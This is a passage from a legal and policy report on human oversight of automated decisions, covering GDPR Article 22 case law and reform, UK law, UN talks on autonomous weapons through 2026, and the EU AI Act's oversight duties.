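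The court suggested a more practical approach, in which it may be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. A bank could tell its refused applicant that the model would have recommended the loan if his file had shown no missed payment last March. He would then know that the missed payment mattered, and that it is worth sending the letter in which the bank admits its mistake. If the bank only told him that the model considers income and payment history, he might send payslips instead.

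A weakness of this kind of explanation is that several different changes would usually have reversed the result. The applicant might have got the loan with a higher income, a smaller debt or a longer record at his current address. If the bank mentions only the income, its statement is true but doesn't help him find the error. The judgment ties the explanation to the right to contest, so there is a good argument that the bank must choose the facts he could plausibly dispute, though the court didn't say this explicitly.

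Dun & Bradstreet had invoked trade secrets, as SCHUFA had. The court held that a company making this claim must give the information it considers secret to the data protection authority or a competent court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally excluded access when it would endanger a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

The court's interpretation concerns automated decisions under Article 22, so the applicant's claim to an explanation still depends on whether the loan officer's involvement is real. An applicant who suspects that the officer's involvement is nominal may have to prove this without the information that would help him do so, unless courts put the burden of proof on the bank, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did with Uber.

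### The United Kingdom writes the phrase into law

The UK Parliament instead used the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 to replace Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. They took effect in February 2026.

Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The definition puts the Working Party's phrase into statute. The profiling requirement is a little like SCHUFA, because both concern how much the profile contributed to the decision. UK courts aren't bound by the SCHUFA judgment, which came after Brexit, but they may take it into account.

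The Act doesn't say what makes human involvement meaningful. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation which kinds of cases do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. These regulations could set the definite thresholds that the EU guidelines lack, such as a minimum set of information for reviewers. A government could also use them to declare a fairly thin review sufficient.

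The Act is more permissive about automation itself. A British bank no longer needs a contract, a law or explicit consent for a solely automated loan decision, unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. The bank still has to tell applicants about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

This changes the incentive to employ a nominal reviewer. In the EU, a bank that claims human involvement avoids both the prohibition and the safeguards. Britain has removed the general prohibition, so the same claim avoids only the safeguards there. Because handling requests for review is fairly inexpensive if few applicants make them, a British bank has less to gain from pretending that a person decides. However, its applicants no longer have the protection of the general prohibition.

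The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, planned new guidance on automated decisions after the Act, with a public consultation before the final version. Its earlier guidance on AI, written for the old law, is more detailed than the Act. In it, the regulator closely follows the Working Party's criteria and also expects reviewers to consider factors beyond the input data. Nothing in the Act's wording suggests that Parliament wanted to abandon these criteria. However, a bank can't learn from the guidance how the government will use its power to make regulations.

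### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission has proposed changes to Article 22 too. They are part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws that it published on 19 November 2025, the date given in noyb's *Digital Omnibus Report V3* (2026), a critical analysis by the Austrian privacy group. (A separate omnibus law has amended the AI Act.)

The Commission would rewrite the first two paragraphs of Article 22. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a rule allowing such decisions "only where" they meet one of the three existing conditions: contract, law or explicit consent. It would also widen the contract condition, so that a bank could rely on it even if a human could have taken the decision. The safeguards in paragraph 3, including human intervention on request, would remain.

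EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new structure moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, wrote that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban. Both seem to overstate the change in wording. A rule that permits something only under three conditions still prohibits it otherwise, and is arguably clearer about this than the current text, which companies had read as giving people only a right to object. But dropping the mention of the person's right could still influence how courts interpret the rest of the rule.

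The change to the contract condition is more important. Under the Working Party's narrow reading, a bank with loan officers could hardly call automation necessary, because the officers are a less intrusive alternative. Under the Commission's recital 38, organisations should also choose the less intrusive option, but only among equally effective automated solutions, so the bank would compare a model with other models and no longer with its own staff.

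Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of EDRi warns in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (Vorniceanu, 2026) that if necessity depends on how a company designs its service, automation can become lawful simply because the business model requires it. An online lender that employs no loan officers could call automated refusals necessary because it has nobody to make them.

One argument for the proposal is that a bank that could lawfully automate its decisions would have less reason to disguise them as human ones. Its applicants would then keep the safeguards of Article 22 and get the explanation that the Court of Justice described in 2025. However, the proposal would make it easier for the bank to do without an officer who actually reads the files.

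### The Council's changing drafts

The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, sought changes to the redraft. Their first compromise, the Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), is dated 20 February. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed it and reported that the changes to the structure of Article 22 appeared to be gone.

They soon came back in a milder form. In April the Council of the EU's explanatory note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) announced a new text on Article 22, which several delegations had requested. The text was meant to preserve the current article's prohibition with limited exceptions and its "rights-based nature". But recital 38 would still clarify that a bank can rely on the contract exception without showing that a human could not have taken the decision. The draft of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital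 Omnibus* (2026), returns to a rights-based opening, beginning with the person's right not to be subject to a solely automated decision.

| Text | Basic rule | Contract exception |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR as adopted | A person has the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision | Applies if the decision is necessary; the Working Party says it isn't if a less intrusive method would work |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | An organisation may decide solely by machine only under one of three conditions | Applies even if a human could decide |
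| Council draft, May 2026 | A person has the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, with three exceptions | Recital 38 accepts it even if a human could decide |
| UK law since February 2026 | An organisation may decide solely by machine if it provides safeguards, with stricter rules for sensitive data | Not needed, except for some uses of sensitive data |

The Council therefore restored the form of Article 22 but kept much of the substance of what the Commission wanted. Because the clarification is only in a recital, the Court of Justice could still read "necessary" strictly, but this would be harder because the legislator added the clarification to discourage that reading.

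None of these EU drafts changes the word "solely" or defines human involvement, so a dispute like the one over Uber's risk team would still depend on the same questions after the reform.

The Council of the EU planned to settle its position in June, and its draft negotiating mandate, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), was on the agenda for a meeting of the member states' ambassadors on 26 June. The item was removed after Germany and seven other states asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a page by the Czech industry association AAVIT. The Council announced agreement on 21 October in a press release, *Digital rulebook* (2026).

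It is less clear what the member states agreed about Article 22. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, published a summary of the mandate that covers personal data, research, cookies and data breach reporting, but does not mention automated decisions. The May draft is a reasonable guide to the Council's direction, but other parts of the text changed considerably over the summer. In April, for instance, the presidency proposed dropping an article on the use of personal data for AI, but The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which relies on noyb, reports that the October text contains that article again under a new number.

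The Council's position isn't law. The Council must still negotiate with the European Parliament, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported in October that talks would begin only once the Parliament had agreed its own position. The Paypers, again relying on noyb, reports that most members of the Parliament's centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules, the centre-left has so far defended the existing ones, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. Until the two institutions agree, EU courts will continue to apply the 2016 wording of Article 22 as the Court of Justice interpreted it in SCHUFA.

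## 2020 to 2026: states negotiate human control of weapons

The guiding principles of 2019 set no minimum level of human involvement. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, proposed binding rules to fill this gap. Under its proposal, states would ban autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects, ban those that target people, and restrict the use of all others. The ICRC was still calling for these rules in November 2026, according to Anews.

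Diplomats informally call this combination of prohibitions and regulations the two-tier approach, as TRANSCEND's *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* explains. The first tier bans weapons that no supervision could make acceptable, and the second sets rules for how people must control the weapons armies may keep.

The drafts that states later discussed have this structure, but their first tier is narrow. The December 2025 draft prohibits weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as IHL requires, and attacks on civilians. IHL already forbids all of this. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked for two rules that go further.

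The ICRC supports a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which they wouldn't create a significant risk of unlawful killings, including of soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also worries that police forces would use them, and that armed groups and criminals would get hold of them. Unlike the argument about dignity, these reasons depend on what the weapons can do and who has them. Better sensors could weaken the concern about surrendering soldiers, but they wouldn't prevent misuse.

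The other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. These remain military objects, whereas a civilian bus is a lawful target only while it carries soldiers. If a commander lets a machine look for tanks, her judgement is therefore less likely to go out of date.

### From a failed conference to a new mandate

The GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) had to give the CCW's Sixth Review Conference a report in December 2021 but couldn't agree on one, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*. Human Rights Watch (2021) urged states to support a binding instrument at the conference anyway, and named other forums in case the CCW failed.

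The conference agreed only to continue the talks. Russia, India and the United States were among the states that doubted the need for a treaty, according to Newstes.ru's *В ООН прервали переговоры о регулировании автономного оружия* (2021), a Russian summary of a Reuters report. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity.

Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly as well, where a majority can adopt a resolution without any state being able to veto it. In December 2024 the Assembly voted by a large majority for further consultations in New York. The vote created no rules for weapons, and the GGE continued to do the detailed drafting.

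The GGE received a new mandate in November 2023 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This meant the experts could write down what the rules might contain without deciding whether they would be a treaty or voluntary guidelines. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the work and revised a "rolling text" after each round of talks. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a version from November 2024 and several from 2025.

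### The December 2025 draft, clause by clause

The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines autonomous weapons much as Directive 3000.09 does. It adds that a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human set its target parameters in advance. Without this addition, the definition would cover almost nothing, for the reason Article 36 gave in 2013.

Under the draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. The draft lists measures that states "should" take to ensure this judgement and control. To see what these measures secure when nobody approves each strike, suppose a commander releases a drone that searches for tanks and attacks them by itself.

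Under the draft, a human has to assess the legal obligations, especially with regard to the effects when the drone identifies, selects and engages targets. The commander can't assess each strike, so she has to judge beforehand what the drone is likely to hit and whether the harm would be lawful. This ensures that a person applies the law, but to a range of possible strikes. The draft doesn't set a deadline for her assessment. Human Rights Watch (2025) objected to relying on limits set long in advance, arguing that proportionality requires a judgement at the time of a specific attack because the situation may change quickly.

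The next measure partly addresses this objection. It requires those responsible for the weapon to be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately, including through limits on target types, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements. If the drone may search only one valley for only 20 minutes, the commander decides shortly before any strike and about a place she can know something about. With a limit on target types, she also knows what can trigger an attack.

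A limit on the number of engagements caps the harm even if the commander has badly misjudged the drone or the valley, whereas the other limits help only as far as her assessment is right. Suppose tests showed that the drone mistakes one civilian lorry in 50 for a tank, and there are ten lorries in the valley. She would expect 0.2 wrongful strikes. But it has snowed, and in snow the drone mistakes half of all lorries for tanks, so she should have expected five. If she has limited the drone to two engagements, it can hit at most two lorries before someone has to decide whether to send it out again.

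A cap on the area, time and number of strikes also makes it harder for a state to avoid legal judgements by calling a whole operation one attack. The state needs a new human decision when it reaches any of these limits, whatever it calls the operation.

To protect the first two measures, the third says that states should ensure the system can't significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. Otherwise, a drone that found no tanks in its valley could learn that lorries often travel with tanks and start attacking lorries in the next valley. The commander's legal assessment would then cover a mission the drone was no longer carrying out. The word "significantly" leaves room for necessary changes, such as flying around a storm, but also for argument about which changes are allowed.

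States should also ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. If the commander still has a radio link, she can reconsider the attack and recall the drone when she learns that a refugee convoy has entered the valley. A self-destruct timer enforces the time limit without a link, but it will not respond to the convoy. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that nobody can recall could still satisfy the clause.

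Another measure would keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and restrict it to military objects. The ICRC saw this as an earlier version of the rule it wanted on military objectives by nature, and regretted that the July 2026 draft had dropped it.

In a separate part on the weapon's whole life cycle, the draft calls on states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". This bias can arise even when a weapon doesn't ask an operator to approve its recommendations. The commander can over-trust the drone before she launches it, for instance by assuming good test results from a desert will hold in a snowy valley. A supervisor with a recall button can also assume that the drone must have had a reason for turning towards a village. The draft doesn't name any measures against the bias itself, but other clauses call for realistic testing, understandable interfaces and training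 in what the weapon can't do, all of which might help.

None of these measures sets a numerical limit. During the final week of talks, the ICRC noted that the text set no maximum area or time and argued that states could therefore hardly call the measures too strict, according to United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript. But without a maximum, a state could also let a drone roam a province for a month and claim to have limited both area and duration.

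### Control of the weapon or of its effects

The draft's opponents feared that "human judgement and control" would require someone to supervise the weapon continuously. Israel raised this concern in the same debate, arguing that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its settings and the decision to activate it, without watching it throughout.

Some states wanted humans to remain able to act on their judgement for as long as a weapon system operates. Singapore replied that an air defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat, so no human could intervene meaningfully, and that constant control contradicts the idea of autonomy.

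The ICRC's position avoids this problem. The ICRC told the group that IHL requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. A ship's crew can do this by switching on the air defence system only when no airliner is within range, even though nobody can stop a particular interception. This resembles the Delft philosophers' view that people can exercise control through an earlier decision. But much then depends on that decision, because the crew may be unable to intervene if an airliner appears unexpectedly.

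States also disagreed about whether the measures were obligations. The ICRC held that all of them were required for every autonomous weapon, though the details would vary. Canada thought the measures should depend on context and didn't regard them as cumulative obligations. Bangladesh warned that wording such as "can limit" would turn essential safeguards into options. By then the chair had proposed dropping the cap on the number of engagements from the list. Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked him to restore it. The ICRC supported them because it considered the cap useful, concrete guidance that didn't repeat the limit on scale.

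In 2025 the United States objected to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It called the phrase a new term that IHL doesn't require, and opposed combining judgement and control in a single standard because states would interpret it differently. It wanted the group to spell out existing legal requirements and specific measures for carrying them out.

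In March 2026 the United States refused to accept "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, written for a disarmament group that favours a ban. Many delegations found the proposed wording too weak. A commander can act carefully and in good faith but have no means of stopping the weapon, so the proposal would have removed the phrase's reference to her power over events.

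Varella also describes a contract in which the wording could matter outside diplomacy. OpenAI reportedly agreed with the US defence department that its AI would not independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". Directive 3000.09, for example, instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". If no law, regulation or policy explicitly requires human control, it is unclear what the clause forbids.

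In the last week of talks, the chair proposed a compromise that put "control" first and attached "human" only to "judgement". Israel and Britain welcomed it, and Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep a weapon lawful. This is true of the tank-hunting drone, which software keeps inside the valley after takeoff. Portugal had argued earlier the same day that control must be inherently human. Human Rights Watch likewise asked states to link the word "human" to both terms in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Under the chair's wording, a state could argue that one program supervising another counts as control, as long as a person exercised judgement at some point.

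### The report of September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus, officially on Friday 4 September, but Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of Saturday. On Friday evening the chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline.

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes a session in which In den Bosch summarised the resulting report for the states preparing the Review Conference. The report describes the weapons it covers, affirms that international humanitarian law applies to them, and sets out related prohibitions. It requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict, and specifies how people are to exercise them. It also includes measures on responsibility and accountability, and measures to reduce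 risks at various stages of a weapon's life.

The description of the weapons covered may have narrowed since December. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair recorded an understanding before the adoption about weapons aimed at a "specific group of targets". He distinguished a formation that the attackers have identified from a class of targets within which the system chooses what to attack. A system that chooses within a class remains covered, but by implication a weapon that may attack only an identified formation seems to fall outside. On that reading, a drone sent to find any tanks in a valley would be an autonomous weapon, but a sensor-fused shell fired at a particular column of tanks would not. This is a sensible way to settle what counts as the target, although states might try to interpret "formation" too broadly.

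Human Rights Watch calls the report "significantly watered down" and blames certain states, including Russia and the United States. By its account, they secured four changes:

- The report no longer refers to the design and development of the weapons.
- Its scope covers only IHL, where earlier drafts covered international law in general.
- It no longer mentions ethical considerations.
- It no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

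The first cut matters because a commander's control depends heavily on engineers' earlier choices. For example, she can't add a recall button on the battlefield. Some duties before use seem to remain, since the chair's summary mentions measures across the life cycle, but a state that builds a weapon badly would now violate fewer of the text's requirements.

Removing the predictability requirement has a similar effect. In August the ICRC had argued that this requirement, together with the ban on weapons whose effects users can't anticipate, puts into practice IHL's prohibition of indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Without the requirement, the commander still has to anticipate the effects, but no clause requires her government to give her a weapon whose behaviour she can predict. The states that objected had grounds to do so, because IHL doesn't use these terms and engineers give them technical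 meanings. In an earlier debate, transcribed by the United Nations, one delegation had proposed a reasonable compromise in which a system would have to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement.

The other two cuts, to the references to human rights law and ethics, narrow the reasons for having a human involved. Human rights law is especially relevant when police use force outside a war, which is one of the ICRC's concerns about weapons that target people. The reference to ethics had given some support to the argument from dignity, which applies even to lawful strikes. In the final report, the purpose of control and human judgement is to comply with the law.

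The chair removed another duty, a paragraph in the December 2025 draft under which states would refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that can't comply with IHL. He explained on 3 September, according to another United Nations transcript, that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal but did not block the text.

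Türkiye put its interpretation on record before the report was adopted. It understood the references to control and human judgement as adding no legal standard to existing IHL, and as not requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also did not accept that the paragraphs worded with "must" reflect customary law, which can bind states whatever treaties they have signed. Türkiye's statement doesn't determine what the report means for other states, but it shows how a government could join the consensus without expecting to change anything about its weapons.

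The ICRC also considers control over effects part of existing law, deriving it from the duty to direct and limit attacks. It concludes that states must already restrict autonomous weapons by area, time and type of target. Türkiye concludes that the wording adds nothing to its existing obligations. The consensus didn't settle this disagreement, and Crootof had warned in 2016 that states could support "meaningful human control" for opposite reasons.

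### The Seventh Review Conference

By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including a majority of the CCW's parties (70 of 128). Austria told the preparatory meeting that the report fell well below its expectations and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Austria still wanted to use the text as the basis for a treaty, and argued that more discussion without that aim would solve nothing.

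Before the conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it start negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). They wanted rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for a binding agreement by the end of the year.

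The United States opposed binding rules and proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*. In March, the United States and Russia had argued that existing law was enough, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

Russia's position on human control differs slightly from the American one. At the preparatory meeting, Russia called human control an important way to ensure compliance with IHL, but insisted that each state should choose the forms and methods of control. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. So Russia accepts the phrase that the United States rejects, but it would let each government decide whether its own weapons meet the requirement, and an outside observer could rarely show that they didn't.

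On the first day, Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state backed the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, but the consensus rule allowed one objection to halt the meeting.

The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The GGE will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol to the CCW, according to Anews. The instrument is to address how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures.

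Supporters of a treaty outnumbered opponents at the conference, but its procedure kept them from prevailing. About 100 countries backed binding rules there, according to *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Cyprus Mail, 2026). In October, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, had approved a resolution calling for negotiations. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that Stop Killer Robots counted 130 supporters of a binding instrument and only about a dozen opponents. These figures measure different things, since voting for a resolution is easier than committing to a treaty, but all of them show far more support than opposition.

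Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. Both reactions are fair, because the group can now draft an instrument rather than just its elements, but any member can still block the result in 2028.

Supporters could also negotiate outside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots has named the UN General Assembly as another forum, and frustrated governments set a precedent when they negotiated the Ottawa Convention on landmines outside the UN process. A new treaty could contain the ban on targeting people and the limits on area, time and number of strikes that the CCW's members can't agree to make binding. It wouldn't bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless they joined. The United States never ratified the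 landmine treaty, but over time it stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpiles, according to WGCU.

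## 2019 to 2026: the EU makes effective oversight a legal duty

While diplomats debated human control of weapons, the EU wrote a duty of human oversight into a law on civilian AI. The duty started as voluntary advice. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the European Commission, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which listed "Human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements.

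The group thought that keeping a human in the loop for every decision was often neither possible nor desirable. Besides a human on the loop, it described a human in command, who oversees the system's overall activity, including its effects on society, and decides whether and when to use it. At the bank, this role would probably fall to the board. The group added that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

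Under the guidelines, the division of work between people and machines should leave "meaningful opportunity for human choice", but the word "meaningful" is not used as a standard for oversight. The expert group supported a 2018 resolution in which the European Parliament called for a ban on weapons systems without meaningful human control over selecting and attacking targets. The group therefore knew the phrase "meaningful human control" but did not apply it to civilian AI.

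The Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020 asked for "appropriate involvement by human beings" in high-risk uses and gave four examples of what this might mean:

- A person reviews the output before it takes effect, as when only a human may reject a claim for social security.
- The output takes effect at once and a person can review it later, as when software refuses a credit card.
- A person monitors the system and can stop it, for example with a button in a driverless car.
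- Designers limit what the system can do, so that the car stops by itself when its sensors become unreliable in poor visibility.

Data protection law already had the first two, and the last two resemble the measures states later discussed for weapons. The White Paper did not specify how well the human has to do any of this.

### How "effective" got into the AI Act

In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which would require that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk systems. It did not explain the word choice. One likely reason is that the Act follows the EU's product safety laws, under which a manufacturer identifies risks and reduces them before selling the product. Under such a law a safeguard has to reduce a risk, so it is not enough that a human took part.

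Parliament and the member states kept the word through three years of negotiations. They changed other parts of the duty:

| Subject | Commission proposal, 2021 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The overseer can "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations | She can "properly understand" the relevant ones |
| Stopping the system | A stop button or similar procedure | The system must also come to a halt in a safe state |
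| Remote biometric identification | Two people confirm each match | Two competent people confirm it separately, but laws on policing and borders can waive this |
| Oversight staff | The organisation using the system decides how to organise them; only a recital mentions their competence | The organisation must choose people with competence, training, authority and support |

The change from "fully" to "properly" was sensible, because even the developers of a large neural network do not fully understand it. The rule on staff was a bigger improvement. Under the proposal, the software company would have had to give the loan officer a good interface, but no article would have required the bank to choose someone who could use it.

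"Meaningful" does appear in the final Act, but again for another purpose. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk system played in certain decisions about them.

### The aim of Article 14

Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires that oversight aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This applies both when people use the system as intended and when they misuse it in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. For example, a company that sells busy banks a screen with a one-click confirmation button can probably foresee that some officers will click without reading.

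Article 14 gives particular weight to risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. This makes the overseer's job harder. If the software company knew that its model misjudged people with seasonal incomes, it could retrain the model or exclude those applicants. The loan officer has to catch the errors that the engineers failed to find or could not fix, with less time and less information about the model than they had.

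The provider has to identify the oversight measures before it sells the system. It can build them in where technically feasible, assign them to the deployer, or do both. For example, the provider could make its software hide the score until the officer has opened the applicant's file, or write in the manual that the bank should have a second officer reread 50 refusals a week. The manual instruction costs the provider less, but whether anyone rereads the refusals depends on the bank.

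The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Apart from one rule on biometric identification, Article 14 does not require a human to review each output. The bank might satisfy it with a head of lending who watches the refusal rates and can stop the model. But under the GDPR, the bank's decisions would then be solely automated, so it would need one of the exceptions in Article 22.

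### What the overseer must be able to do

The provider must supply the system in a way that gives the overseer five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate":

1. She can understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that she can detect and deal with anomalies.
2. She can remain aware of automation bias, especially if the system gives recommendations for human decisions.
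3. She can interpret the output correctly, for instance with the help of interpretation tools.
4. She can decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. She can intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The loan officer can have the second ability, awareness of automation bias, and still defer to a low score. A warning on her screen might satisfy this item, but experiments would be needed to show whether it changes her decisions.

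The fourth item contains several powers. If the officer disregards a score, she judges the application without it. If she overrides the model's recommendation to refuse a loan, she grants the loan. Reversing presumably means undoing a result that has already taken effect, such as a refusal letter that went out last week. A bank could easily let her disregard and override outputs but have no procedure for reversing them.

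It is also less obvious how to safely stop a bank's lending model than a machine with moving parts. If the head of lending suspends the model, the software could hold all new applications until someone reads them, or it could refuse them automatically. Both options stop the model, but applicants are safe only if their applications are held.

All five abilities depend partly on the deployer. The software company can provide an override button, but it can't stop the bank from reprimanding an officer who presses it too often.

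### Two people for each biometric match

Article 14 has one stricter rule, for remote biometric identification systems. These systems identify people at a distance, usually without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it.

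Suppose a stadium's cameras wrongly match 100 visitors to a list of banned fans, and a reviewer working alone would wrongly confirm 20 of these matches. If two reviewers make mistakes independently of each other, they will both confirm only about 4. If the second reviewer sees that the first has confirmed a match and simply agrees, all 20 errors remain. Separate reviews would probably leave between 4 and 20 errors, because a blurry photo that misleads one reviewer is likely to mislead the other.

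The rule's effect therefore depends largely on the word "separately". But Recital 73 of the Act makes the rule fairly easy to satisfy. The two reviewers may come from the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and automatic logging of their checks by the system can be enough. A two-person check can still be largely symbolic, as in the Uber case.

The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match in these areas can lead to arrest or deportation, and they are probably where most remote identification takes place. The Act separately prohibits the police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output, so someone still has to be involved, but that could be a single officer.

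### What the bank has to do

Article 26 requires the bank to follow the provider's instructions when using the model and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to VDE, a German technology association, the bank must also ensure that its input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, and suspend the system if risks or malfunctions arise. If it breaches Article 26, it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

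"Support" could be the most useful of the four conditions for the loan officer, since it might include time, colleagues to consult and a manager who backs her decisions, but the Act doesn't define the term. The article also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. It doesn't set a minimum time per file or a maximum number of files per officer.

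This leaves room for weak evidence. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume it proves they have assigned oversight properly. A chart can show who has authority, but it shows very little about the officer's competence and nothing about whether they have ten seconds or ten minutes per file.

A bank that uses a credit model must also assess the model's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. Under Article 27 of the Act, the assessment must describe how the bank will carry out human oversight, and the bank must notify the authority of the results. A 2026 amendment lets the bank refer to, or copy from, its data protection impact assessment. The bank should therefore give the two regulators matching accounts of the officer's role, including whether she decides every case or only monitors the model.

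### Effective by what measure?

The Act does not define effective oversight, but it is more specific about the model. Article 15 requires the provider's instructions to declare the model's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. No article requires the same figure for the model and its overseer together, although the decisions applicants receive depend on both.

To see how much the choice of measure matters, suppose the model gets 60 of 1,000 applications wrong. The officer corrects 30 of these errors but also changes 20 correct results.

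She has caught half of the model's errors, but she has also made 20 new ones, so the total has fallen only from 60 to 50. If most of her new errors are refusals of people with foreign names, she may have increased the risk to fundamental rights despite reducing the number of errors. The bank could call her oversight effective based on either the share of the model's errors she caught or the fall in total errors, and an anti-discrimination body could reasonably disagree.

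Oversight under Article 14 aims to reduce risk, so the discriminatory refusals should count against the officer. However, the article requires only that people "can" oversee the system effectively, and it lists abilities, not results. A provider could therefore argue that it has complied once she has all five abilities, whatever she does with them.

The Act's rules on risk management offer one way to fill this gap. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they define in advance. The Act permits the software company to include the human in these tests but doesn't clearly require it. For instance, the company could require trial users to catch at least 70% of the errors planted in a set of files.

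It is also unclear who would have to prove that oversight works. For credit scoring, the software company assesses its own compliance, without an outside inspector, and must demonstrate it to an authority on request. The company can test its interface on volunteers but doesn't know how the bank's officers work, and the bank usually can't examine how the model was built. Both could meet their formal obligations without anyone checking whether these officers catch this model's errors.

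Article 14 covers the whole period of use, but the provider assesses the system before the sale. An officer who reads carefully in January may have stopped by December, perhaps because the model was right 200 times in a row. Article 72 requires the provider to keep monitoring whether its system complies with the Act, including Article 14. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. If the template included fields for the number of overrides and the results of occasional tests with planted errors, authorities could see whether oversight was getting worse.

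### Draft standards and guidelines

The EU leaves many such details to harmonised standards, which translate legal requirements into technical specifications, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but if a system complies with an officially published one, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A standard on human oversight could therefore determine what "effectively" means for most providers.

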